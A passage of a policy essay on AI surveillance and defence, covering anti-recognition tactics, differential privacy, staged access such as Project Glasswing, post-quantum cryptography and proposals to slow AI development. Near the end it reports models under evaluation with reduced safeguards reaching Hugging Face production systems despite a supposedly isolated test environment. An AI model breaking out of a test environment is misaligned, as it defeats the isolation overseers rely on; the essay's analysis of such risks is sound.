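Simple methods have a mixed record. Protesters in Hong Kong in 2019 wore masks, carried umbrellas and shone lasers at cameras, but *How Autocrats Weaponize AI* (Cevallos, 2025) mentions reports that police still identified some of them with the help of AI and arrested them. These reports don't show how many others avoided identification, so we can't judge from them how well masks work.

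Cameras can also be used to recognise people by how they walk. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip* describes software from the Chinese company Watrix that measures stride, posture and arm movement. It can reportedly identify someone from behind at up to 50 metres with more than 90 per cent accuracy. That would be far too inaccurate to search a city for unknown dissidents, but it could help pick one person out of twenty suspects.

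Police gain an advantage over time because a protester can't update a disguise after being filmed. The Insider reports that Belarusian security services have used newer software to re-examine photographs and video of the 2020 and 2021 protests, and have identified people whose faces were blurred or partly covered. Some went to prison years after the protests. Covering every face with a solid block before posting a video is safer than altering faces subtly, because the block permanently removes the information, but this doesn't protect people filmed by the police's own cameras.

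In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Barez, Friend and colleagues list face cloaking that survives software updates as an unsolved problem. They add that cloaking tools make individuals responsible for a problem that institutions created, are likely to help disadvantaged people least, and may provoke heavier surveillance. A cloaking tool is worth using when it takes little money or effort and the face would otherwise be unprotected, but it doesn't justify taking bigger risks.

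According to The Insider, Russia had connected only about 7 per cent of its 15 million cameras to AI by May 2026, but people can't see which ones.

### Keeping records apart

Data minimisation means collecting less data, deleting it sooner and avoiding a common identifier such as a national ID number. It works because nobody can link records that were never collected or have been deleted. Private Internet Access, a VPN company that kept no logs of its users' activity, closed and wiped its servers in Hong Kong in 2020 after a new security law let police seize them without a warrant.

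The organisation holding the data has to cooperate, and the law may forbid it to do so. In 2022 India ordered VPN providers to log users' personal information and keep it for up to five years, and many providers moved their servers out of the country. A bill that Turkey's parliament passed in April 2026 would keep children under 15 off social media by checking ages through the government's identity portal. Vesteinsson warns that if the bill takes full effect, every account will be tied to a real name in a country that regularly imprisons people for what they post. Age checks create risks in democracies too. In 2025 a breach at a contractor for the social platform Discord may have exposed 70,000 photographs of identity documents that users had submitted to prove their age.

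An organisation that still needs statistics can use differential privacy, which adds noise to the data. In a simple version, a health agency asks people in a survey whether they have used an illegal drug. Each person's phone sends the true answer with probability 3/4 and the opposite answer with probability 1/4.

If the true share of drug users is p, the share of yes answers will be about

(3/4)p + (1/4)(1 − p) = 1/4 + p/2.

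If 35 per cent of answers are yes, then p/2 is 0.10 and the true share of people who have used the drug is about 20 per cent. The agency can estimate this share but can't prove from any single answer that the person has used the drug, because many of the people recorded as saying yes never have.

The privacy parameter measures how much one answer can reveal. A drug user is three times as likely as a non-user to answer yes (3/4 against 1/4), so the parameter is ln 3, or about 1.1. In general, a parameter of ε means that changing one person's data can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e^ε. A lower value gives better privacy.

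A noisy answer can't prove that someone uses the drug, but it is still evidence. If 20 per cent of people use the drug, someone whose recorded answer is yes has a 43 per cent chance of being a user (0.15 ÷ 0.35), and someone whose answer is no has an 8 per cent chance. A government willing to punish innocent people might act on a 43 per cent chance. Repeating the question reveals more if the phone adds fresh noise each time. Five yes answers in a row would raise the probability to 98 per cent. The phone can prevent this by storing its first noisy answer and sending that one every time.

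More noise gives better privacy but less accurate statistics. With 1,000 respondents, a survey that recorded true answers would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points. With the noise in the example, it is about 6 points. If phones reported the true answer only 55 per cent of the time, a recorded yes would raise the probability that the respondent's true answer was yes from 20 per cent to just 23, but the margin of error would reach 31 points, making the survey useless.

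Differential privacy protects people only if the data collector agrees to use it or their own devices add the noise. Barez and colleagues argue that strong privacy guarantees impose a statistical penalty on aggressors for each additional record. That is true of an agency bound by the guarantee, but a police force that wants names has no reason to accept it. Noise added by phones also does little good if an authoritarian government controls the phones' software. Differential privacy is most useful for hospitals, companies and statistics offices that want totals, since it leaves a future government with less data to seize.

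### Explaining and auditing flags

If a person knows why software flagged her, she can dispute the reason. One kind of explanation is counterfactual. For example, the system would not have flagged her if her electricity use had been 20 per cent lower. Barez and colleagues also want certificates showing that a trait such as ethnicity can't affect a score by more than a set amount, and logs that let outsiders check what a system did without seeing the underlying data. Courts could then test an agency's claims about software that nobody outside the agency understands.

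This could help in countries where secrecy is the main difficulty. Barez and colleagues' examples include a Dutch system that scored people for welfare fraud and an American one that scored air travellers, which legislators learned about only through leaks. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers Detail How AI Systems Can Enable Authoritarianism* quotes Sania and colleagues' similar concern about decision-making that "resists explainability and thus evades effective oversight".

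Explanations would have helped much less in Xinjiang. Many of the platform's rules were so simple that they needed little explaining, and detainees had no independent court that could overrule the officials. Sania and colleagues compared systems in democracies and autocracies and found "symbolic safeguards" and gaps in oversight in both. An explanation can become a symbolic safeguard if an agency discloses only the parts that make it look fair.

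Researchers can sometimes audit a system without permission. Human Rights Watch did this with the Xinjiang police app, and InterSecLab did it with Max, even though Max shuts down when it detects analysis tools. Such audits require a copy of the software and considerable skill, but no help from the government. The findings can show the public which apps to avoid and help foreign governments decide which companies to sanction.

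Max is also an example of how an operator can defeat an outside audit. VK can change what the app does from its servers, for one account at a time, without an update or any visible sign. An auditor's phone could run a harmless version while a journalist's runs a different one. InterSecLab concludes that no single analysis can fully describe the app.

### What researchers have left undone

Barez and colleagues tried to measure how much attention machine-learning researchers give to such protections. They searched the papers accepted at three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, for keywords including "differential privacy", "interpretability" and "invisibility cloak", and charted the percentage that matched. They conclude that mainstream researchers give safeguards only limited attention.

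The count is a rough guide and is probably too high. A paper that mentions an "attention head", a component of a language model, counts as work on interpretability even if it would never help anyone contest a police decision. Only five of the search terms concern tools that citizens could use themselves. However, the search would miss a useful paper that describes its method in different words.

The researchers identify four gaps. Hardly anyone measures whether systems in use have safeguards. Some of the necessary techniques don't exist yet. Public bodies almost never turn on existing safeguards by default. And authoritarian governments already have so much more power than their citizens that the researchers think even small defensive advances matter.

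Their three research directions are privacy protection that works at large scale, explanations with formal guarantees, and adversarial tools for citizens. Some targets are specific, such as training models with billions of parameters under differential privacy while losing less than 3 per cent of their accuracy. They admit that neither encryption nor differential privacy can stop a government from making people install cameras, and that officials can outlaw the tools or ignore an audit.

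Barez and colleagues reject the sceptics' view that an arms race against the state is futile. They argue that even partly degrading surveillance can make repression more expensive or create doubt in court, and they cite Tor and the email encryption program PGP as cheap tools that gave citizens more power. Their point about expense holds where officers have to check each match, since a tool that doubles the number of false matches doubles the work of checking them. It is weaker where the police detain everyone the system flags, because the same tool would then put more innocent people in prison.

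In authoritarian countries, giving people access to existing tools and maintaining that access seems more urgent than solving the remaining technical problems. Russians, for example, had good enough encryption in WhatsApp until the government blocked the app.

### Money and training

Activists often have old equipment, little money and no training. Cevallos, who works for CANVAS, which trains nonviolent movements, writes that activists often wait a year or more after a technology becomes widely available before they get the resources to counter its misuse. This is a practitioner's estimate, but even a much shorter delay would be serious. Open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a police force could be running a capable model on its own computers before local activists have had any training on it.

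CANVAS's *Closing the Gap* reports a survey of activists and partners in which 97.1 per cent wanted to learn more about using AI in their work and 91 per cent wanted continuing education. People who already work with a training organisation are likely to want training, so these figures are weak evidence about activists in general. They do suggest that lack of interest isn't holding the training back.

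Donors should be careful about what they buy, since some of the best protection against AI monitoring contains no AI and costs nothing to install. Signal, for example, encrypts messages with ordinary mathematics, though both CANVAS and Cevallos mistakenly describe it as using AI to do this. Amnesty International's Mobile Verification Toolkit, which looks for traces of spyware on a phone, is also free. The expensive part is finding someone who can teach a trade union branch to use such tools correctly and come back when the threats change.

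CANVAS also asks for emergency money, legal help and relocation for people the state has already targeted, because software doesn't help much once officers arrive. It concedes that states will always have more money, data and computing power than movements do, but argues that movements can still win through skill and adaptability. Some movements have won this way, but that is a poor reason to give movements less money.

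Even the organisations that track repression seem short of funds. Vesteinsson's survey of internet freedom covered 38 countries in 2026, after Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 others. Freedom House asked readers for donations in the note announcing the change. It has also called for more investment in anti-censorship tools and the researchers and civic groups behind them.

### When the same tools protect criminals

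Police in democracies object that encryption shields criminals. An officer with a warrant could have a telephone company tap a suspect's landline, but a company that uses end-to-end encryption has no messages to hand over, however serious the crime. People can share images of child abuse without anyone else seeing them. VPNs cause similar problems, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that some hosting companies build them into services designed for criminals.

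Supporters of encryption reply that the police have more proportionate methods than restricting everybody's tools. In February 2025, for example, Australia, Britain and the United States imposed sanctions on Zservers, a hosting company in Russia that had supported ransomware gangs. This is a good answer when criminals depend on a company with servers and bank accounts, but it is less convincing when two people exchange abuse images in encrypted messages. The police then need an informer, an undercover officer or one of the phones. Supporters of encryption ought to admit that the police will miss some cases they would have found by reading messages.

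In client-side scanning, the phone checks each message before encrypting it, typically against a list of known illegal images, and reports any match. The app that police in Urumqi forced residents to install worked in much the same way, and its list included readings from the Quran. A scanner built to find child abuse images would need only a new list to find banned sermons, and whoever controls the list could change it without users knowing. Barez and colleagues report that hundreds of academics and technical experts have objected to such scanning as incompatible with privacy and the presumption of innocence.

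Democratic governments have kept trying to get access to encrypted data. A leaked paper from a European Union expert group in 2024 made 42 recommendations, which Barez and colleagues read as a call to revive mass data retention and create state back doors into encryption. The British government ordered Apple to build a back door, and Apple withdrew its strongest encryption for iCloud storage in response, according to TechRadar's *From age verification to weakening encryption*. That left law-abiding customers with less protection against both hackers and the state. In March 2026 Utah also passed a law requiring pornography sites to work out whether visitors from the state were using VPNs to avoid its age checks, which could lead sites to treat all encrypted traffic as suspect.

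An encryption back door would help police catch some criminals, because many are careless and use whatever came with their phone. More careful criminals could switch to other encryption software, since the methods are public. Searching a particular suspect's phone under a warrant is a better compromise, because it leaves everyone else's encryption intact. But these searches also keep the spyware industry in business, and its customers include governments that use its products against journalists.

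## Getting protection into use first

After somebody invents a protection, other people still have to manufacture it, make it work with existing equipment, install it and keep it running. Funders, governments and AI developers have four main ways to speed this up. One is staged access, which means giving a powerful AI model to vetted defenders before the general public gets it.

| Method | What it speeds up | When it works | How it goes wrong |
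|---|---|---|---|
| Research funding | Invention | Few people work on the problem yet | Nobody adopts the result |
| Guaranteed purchases | Production and falling prices | The buyer can describe and test the product in advance | Sellers pass the test without solving the problem |
| Standards | Adoption by many organisations at once | Everyone's equipment has to work together | The standard contains a weak design |
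| Staged access | Repairs | Defenders can act quickly on what they find | Findings pile up, or the wrong people get access |

### Funding research and buying early

Sandberg estimates that the American projects to build an atomic bomb and land on the Moon each brought their technology forward by at least a decade, but they took a noticeable part of a superpower's budget. Protective research rarely gets such sums. A modest grant usually achieves most in a neglected field, because early research on a subject tends to teach a lot, while later results take more work. Sandberg thinks an unglamorous technology is often a good sign. New grants also meet less resistance than limits on research, though he warns that academics may follow money too readily.

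Buyers can help to bring down the price of a technology, as they did with solar power. When manufacturers shipped more modules, their workers gained experience and the companies standardised and improved their designs. This helps to explain why the price fell by 20 per cent each time the total shipped doubled.

At that rate, halving the price takes about 8.6 times the original volume, and a 90 per cent cut takes nearly 1,300 times. An early purchase therefore lowers the price much more than a late one of the same size. When manufacturers have shipped 1,000 modules, an order for another 1,000 cuts the price by a fifth, but once they have shipped a million, the same cut takes another million. These figures overstate what buyers can achieve if part of the price fall came from research that would have happened anyway. Lower prices also increase sales, so we can't tell from the two trends alone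 how much each caused the other.

A guaranteed purchase is a buyer's promise, made before a product exists, to pay for it once it does. For example, a group of cities could promise to buy 10,000 crowd counters at $200 each if an independent laboratory confirms that they record no faces. Suppose a company needs $1 million to develop the counter and $80 to make each one. With the promise, it would have $1.2 million left after production costs, enough to cover development. If it expected to sell only 2,000 without the promise, it would have $240,000 left and wouldn't start.

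The cities pay nothing if every company fails, but they have to write a good test in advance. Writing one is feasible for a requirement like "records no faces" but much harder for "protects democracy". Volume also matters less for software, because an extra copy costs almost nothing. Money for software does more good if it pays for the first reliable version, independent security checks and years of maintenance.

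### Why one willing funder can be enough

The unilateralist's curse makes a harmful project more likely when many people can start it independently. Sandberg points out that the same mechanism helps a good project, because it can go ahead even if most funders wrongly reject it. Suppose 20 foundations each have a 10 per cent chance of recognising a useful project. The chance that all of them reject it is 0.9^20, or 12 per cent, so it has an 88 per cent chance of being funded. If a single ministry with the same judgement decided, the chance would be 10 per cent.

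More funders aren't always better, though, because funders don't know in advance which projects are good. Suppose each foundation has a 30 per cent chance of backing a good project and a 2 per cent chance of backing a harmful one by mistake. With 20 foundations, the good project is almost certain to get money, and the harmful one has a 33 per cent chance. With 40, the good project's chance barely changes, while the harmful one's rises to 55 per cent. Funders can safely act alone on work that would do little damage if they were wrong, such as translating a security guide. They should consult each other before paying for research into new ways of breaking encryption.

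A single funder can pay for an invention but can't make thousands of banks, phone makers and ministries install it. The advantage of needing only one willing funder therefore mostly disappears after the research stage.

### The adaptation buffer

Defenders have more time to prepare when a dangerous capability spreads slowly. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner argues that defenders should make the most of the adaptation buffer, the period when they know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI but most attackers can't do it yet.

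The buffer exists because a new capability is expensive at first, so the developers with the most computing power usually reach it before anyone else. Better chips and algorithms then make it cheaper to reproduce. For example, training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. If anyone publishes a model's parameters, others can use the model without paying to train it.

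The same improvements help the leading developers stay ahead, but their lead matters less when a model becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability. If a model is good enough to help a novice attack a power grid, it remains dangerous after better models appear. Defenders can sometimes use the better models to stop such an attack, though Toner doesn't think they should rely on this alone.

She compares the problem to a world where building a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Trying to restrict a fixed AI capability forever would likewise become more invasive and less effective. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had similarly argued in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) that controlling which systems exist becomes less feasible as the number of developers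 grows.

Epoch AI's latest estimate puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months on average, but it varies widely between tasks. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. On a harder test with 41 browser flaws, the best closed models gained the ability to run their own code about 20 times, and Kimi K3 never did.

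The buffer had therefore largely run out for attacks on weakly defended networks but not for the hardest attacks on browsers. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so those models could do more in the comparison than an ordinary customer could get them to do.

Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by delaying wide release, and that researchers could do so by predicting dangerous capabilities earlier so that defenders start sooner. Defenders can also do much of the work without AI. Her examples include training the operators of critical infrastructure, planning for recovery after a major cyberattack and stockpiling protective equipment for a pandemic.

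She doesn't promise that this will be enough. A newly found technique could suddenly make models people have already downloaded much better at hacking, leaving almost no buffer. Several threats could also arrive together, or infrastructure operators could be too slow. The letter that OpenAI and Anthropic backed in August 2026 gave organisations only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

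### What Project Glasswing found and what people repaired

Anthropic began a large trial of staged access, Project Glasswing, in April 2026. It withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public but gave it to selected organisations to find and repair flaws in important software. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase among the first partners. In June, Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations to the existing group of about 50 partners, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

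Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its own systems, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Partners can repair their own products, but much of the internet also depends on open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself.

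| Serious flaws in open-source software, by 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Found, by the model's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, nearly all by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as serious after checking | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

When people checked flaws the model had reported, 91 per cent were real, though some were less serious than it had estimated. But only 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to maintainers had been fixed. Anthropic expected more fixes soon, because maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. It also conceded that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Companies using a different Anthropic model on their own code fixed over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, since they didn't have to wait for volunteers.

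The gap between findings and fixes looked worse by November. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, with only 217 marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes since September. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, decided that 19 of 34 published reports weren't vulnerabilities.

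These figures cover only part of the project. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record covers only open-source software, so it omits repairs that Microsoft or Cisco made to their own products. Dividing 217 by 37,966 is also misleading, because maintainers can't repair flaws that nobody has reported to them. But outsiders can't check what the partners repaired privately. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier objects to being asked to trust Anthropic and doubts that Mythos is better at this than other models.

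Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. An average like this can mislead, because flaws that are still open have no repair time to count. If maintainers repair ten flaws in two weeks each and leave 90 open for six months, the average is still two weeks. The share of flaws repaired within 90 days of being reported would be a better measure.

Money should go to the slowest step. Suppose a project receives 60 valid reports a month and can repair 20, so its backlog grows by 40 a month. A model that finds twice as many flaws makes the backlog grow faster, but paying for 40 more repairs a month stops the growth. Checking reports first also helps. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft in which people and software reduced thousands of AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects.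 The software company Red Hat fixed 400 open-source flaws directly, according to *Red Hat’s Lightwell Project Remediates 400 Open-Source Vulnerabilities* (Poireault, 2026).

Staged access also leaves people out. Smaller organisations outside Glasswing had to wait for others' repairs or use weaker models. In June 2026 the US government required Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. Woodward and Rogoyski report that Anthropic had no quick way to tell foreign users from Americans and switched both models off worldwide. Companies and public bodies in allied countries suddenly lost access. A defender who depends on a foreign model can therefore lose it partway through repairs.

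OpenAI has also adopted staged access. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that in September the company said it would release its Astra model broadly but at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers.

### Replacing the internet's encryption

Quantum-resistant encryption is a test of whether people can prepare for a threat they have foreseen. Much of today's encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could solve many of them. Cryptographers developed methods based on different problems, and the US standards institute, NIST, published its first finished standards for these methods in 2024, before anyone had built such a computer.

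Organisations have been much slower to adopt quantum-resistant algorithms. They have to find every place where they use the old encryption methods, including in equipment that nobody can update. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the US government moved its deadline for federal systems from 2035 to 2030, and that Google aims to finish by 2029. The government is also using its purchases to encourage adoption by requiring new national security systems to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027.

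Waiting is risky even if nobody can break the old encryption yet. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted communications (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). Suppose a journalist's messages must stay secret for ten years, her messaging service needs four years to change its encryption, and someone will be able to break the old method 12 years from now. Messages she sends in the third and fourth years would become readable before their ten years are up. To protect all her messages, the service would have to finish the change within two years.

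AI then added a threat that the original timetable didn't account for. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that researchers using Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed quantum-resistant method for digital signatures. They also improved an attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

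In November Anthropic shared a theoretical attack on lattice problems, which involve grids of points in many dimensions and underlie two of the new standards. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, concluded that the attack would take vastly more computation than known attacks and would need a large quantum computer. But it implied that making the standards' keys larger would add less security than people had believed. The group still recommended adopting the standards, because a quantum computer could break the older systems far more easily.

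A more urgent announcement followed on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses don't affect NIST's new standards. Even so, both companies now plan to replace their own encryption in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now, and to finish critical systems earlier. They had told the US government and withheld their methods. Three days earlier, in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight large technology companies had backed the government's call for everyone to move faster.

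Early research clearly helped. Because cryptographers had prepared for quantum computers, their new standards were ready when AI found weaknesses in the older methods. If they had waited for proof that the older methods were failing, defenders would have had to design and test replacements in a hurry. Adoption was much less successful. Two of the companies best placed to foresee AI's progress had planned to take several more years to protect their own systems.

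The lattice results show the risk of choosing a protection early. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call the general problem an evidence dilemma, because acting too soon can entrench something that doesn't work and waiting can leave people exposed. Following CIRG's advice reduces both risks. Engineers can combine two methods based on different mathematics, so that an attacker has to break both, and design systems that let them replace either method quickly.

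### How to tell whether protection is ahead

The number of people who have the protection and the time the others will have to wait for it are more informative measures than the deadlines a government announces, the grants a funder makes or the flaws a developer finds. Governments, funders and developers can do all of these things without making anyone safer.

| Indicator | What to measure | What can mislead |
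|---|---|---|
| Deployment share | The share of likely targets whose protection is switched on | Counting organisations that have a plan |
| Repair time | The share of reported flaws that users have installed repairs for within 90 days | Averaging only completed repairs |
| Relative research speed | How much AI speeds up protective work compared with other work | Counting papers or relying on impressions |
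| Time remaining | Months until a widely available model can do the same harm | Using a general lag for a specific task |

For encryption, deployment share would mean the percentage of connections that use a quantum-resistant method and the percentage of old equipment that can't use one, figures that government deadlines don't provide.

In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose ways to compare how much AI speeds up safety and capabilities research inside AI companies. A company could test AI systems on both kinds of research, or ask staff on each side how much AI speeds up their work. Randomised comparisons of people working with and without AI would be more reliable but take more effort. Measuring both matters because both kinds of research can accelerate while protection falls behind. If AI doubles the speed of safety research and triples that of capabilities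 research, safety research becomes a third slower relative to capabilities research. Chan and colleagues warn that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure.

The indicators are most useful together. Suppose widely available models will match a restricted one in six months. If it takes one month to check a flaw, half a month to write the repair and three months to install it, defenders have to find the flaw within the first six weeks. A project that spends all six months searching may find many flaws but will leave many users unprotected.

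### When defensive work helps attackers

A tool that finds flaws produces the same information whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. Each flaw that defenders find but don't repair makes their records more valuable to a thief, so a better search tool can make people less safe, at least for a while. Developers can reduce the danger by limiting who sees the records and matching the number of searches to the number of repairs people can make.

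Testing can also cause harm directly. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had reached Hugging Face's production systems during an evaluation. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and believed the test environment was isolated. Woodward and Rogoyski blame the incident on human decisions about safeguards and isolation, and reject the idea that the models "went rogue". Testers need to secure the test environment before measuring how dangerous a model is.

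Anthropic and OpenAI defend their cryptography research by citing the leading cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who argues that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is strong if adversaries are only months behind, because the research then gives defenders a warning they wouldn't otherwise have. It is weaker for a discovery that nobody else could make for many years. The short lag between leading models and widely available ones favours doing the research, but publishing the details is a separate decision. The companies withheld their methods, which gave defenders time to switch but made it hard for outsiders to judge how urgent the switch is.

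For any dual-use project, a funder can estimate how many months sooner defenders will be ready if it succeeds, and how many months sooner attackers will be able to do harm. If the second number is larger, the project reduces the defenders' head start, even if everyone working on it wants to protect people. Both estimates will be rough, but to make them the funder has to consider who will install the protection.

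### What changes when the state is the adversary

In cybersecurity, software makers and their customers usually want the same flaws fixed, and the attacker can't stop them from installing the fix. With AI surveillance, the attacker may be a government that runs the network and writes the law. Some cybersecurity methods still work in that case, especially those that don't need the government's help.

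Repairs to ordinary products are the security measures that best extend to people targeted by surveillance. When a phone maker fixes a flaw, spyware companies lose a way into dissidents' phones as well as bankers', and dissidents don't have to apply for access to a restricted model. Governments also have less reason to block these updates, since their own officials use the same phones. Sandberg expects differential technological development to meet opposition when one side can gain only at the other's expense. A protection that the state also needs avoids some of that conflict, unlike a tool made only for its opponents.

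Research funding can also help citizens of authoritarian countries, because one willing funder abroad can pay for work that their government would never support. Standards and guaranteed purchases depend more on governments and large companies, but they can still help these citizens if foreign manufacturers build the protection into products sold everywhere.

The adaptation buffer is a less useful guide. It depends on dangerous users having to wait for a capability to become cheap, but a wealthy police ministry can commission the software as soon as it exists. Poorer governments often do have to wait, and people in those countries can watch what richer police forces buy and use the time to train activists or delete sensitive records. But they can't repair a police camera the way a maintainer repairs a program, because the camera's owner wants it to recognise faces.

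Staged access raises the difficult question of who counts as a defender. Anthropic has said it will work with the US and allied governments to add partners to Glasswing. These governments can identify important banks and power companies, but they may overlook a small group of exiles whose messages the Chinese police want to read. They also have their own intelligence agencies. The NSA protects American networks and intercepts foreign communications, and the US government learned of the weaknesses in current cryptography before the public did. Nothing public suggests that the agency exploited them, and telling the government early helped start a national repair effort. Still, a foreign journalist can only trust that the agency held back. Developers could make that trust easier by telling several independent defenders about weaknesses at the same time, including the makers of encrypted messaging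 apps, and by agreeing in advance on a date for publishing the details.

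## Slowing harmful uses: bans, export controls and developers' refusals

Delaying the harmful use also lengthens the head start. In the earlier hypothetical rollout, delaying the harmful use by a year prevented as much harm as starting the protection a year sooner. Advocates of differential technological development have mostly focused on speeding up protection, since that requires fewer people to agree. Some critics think speeding up protection is not nearly enough.

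### Whether speeding up protection is enough

Buterin writes in *d/acc* that the most compelling criticism of his approach came from people who work on AI safety. They accept that half a century is enough time to build good defences. But if human-level AI is three years away, and superintelligence three years after that, most of those defences won't be ready. Governments would also have to slow the dangerous work, with rules that may upset powerful people.

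Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are pessimistic about accelerating defence because some technologies, such as biological weapons, look much easier to attack with than to defend against. More time wouldn't remove this doubt. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers human extinction a likely result of the current course. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional capacity to stop dangerous AI work everywhere, and eventually to use it for a halt that could last decades.

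Their doubt applies to only some kinds of protection against surveillance. Encryption is cheap and works well, so speeding it up makes sense. Hiding a face from every camera in a city is much more like the biological case, since one clear image can be enough to identify someone. Slowing the harmful use matters most when defence is this hard.

A halt on the most advanced AI would be a poor remedy for surveillance, though. Police already have the face recognition they need to find a known protester, and stopping the next generation of models wouldn't remove it. Barnett and Scher rate four possible futures by their risk of bad lock-in, such as a stable worldwide dictatorship, and give their preferred halt a middling score, the same as light regulation.

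### Buterin's reply

Buterin would start with legal liability. He likes making the users of AI liable because they decide what it does, but some users are anonymous or have too little money to pay for a catastrophe. He would therefore also consider holding liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service. He prefers liability to detailed rules because such rules go out of date. For example, a 2024 California bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and soon afterwards the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a leading model for about $6 million.

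He concedes that liability doesn't reach militaries and others who are above the law. That is a serious gap for surveillance, since a police ministry in an authoritarian state has little to fear from its own courts. Liability could still affect the ministry's suppliers if they have offices or bank accounts in a country where victims can sue.

Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment if he became convinced that liability was too weak. He suggests putting a trusted component in every industrial AI chip that would let it keep running only if it received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the three bodies couldn't exempt one army's data centre from a shutdown. Consumer devices would be exempt,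 and Buterin expects the nuisance of a weekly check to discourage anyone from extending the scheme to them.

The pause would gain time for other work, and he thinks a year in "wartime mode" could be worth a hundred years of complacency. He calls both proposals stopgaps, because whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. Because the pause is all-or-nothing, it would also stop most of the computing that defenders use to find and repair flaws, so it would do more for protections that depend on people, such as passing laws and replacing old equipment. It would hardly affect face recognition, which police can run on ordinary computers.

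### What one company's delay achieves

In November 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced a much smaller delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company had put off its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives an estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group thinks its model slightly underestimates the effect.

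The group expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to help build the next one.

| Measure | Full automation of AI research arrives later by | Automation of nearly all office work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait, which Amodei proposes as law | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

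Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that the 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months. The delay is this short because researchers would keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

In the rollout example, postponing the harmful use by two or three days would prevent about 1 per cent of the harm. Postponing it by 126 days would prevent about 41 per cent, as long as the protection kept spreading at full speed. All these delays are median estimates from a model of how AI research speeds up, and the uncertainty around each is wide, so they are better for comparing policies than for planning dates.

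The two or three days also leave out part of what Anthropic gained. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the time was mainly for improving the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the parameters a thief would need to copy it. Six weeks of security work could keep a dangerous model out of other hands for much longer than that.

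Amodei and the forecasters disagree about whether to go further and pause AI development. Amodei thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so the United States should pause soon and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he thinks the United States should resume as slowly as it could without losing. Both positions are untested and depend on what China would do.

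### Where a ban could hold

For surveillance, slowing particular uses is more practical than slowing AI in general. The technologies behind AI monitoring differ greatly in how well they meet Sandberg's conditions for a ban that works: visible infrastructure, low demand or a single point of enforcement.

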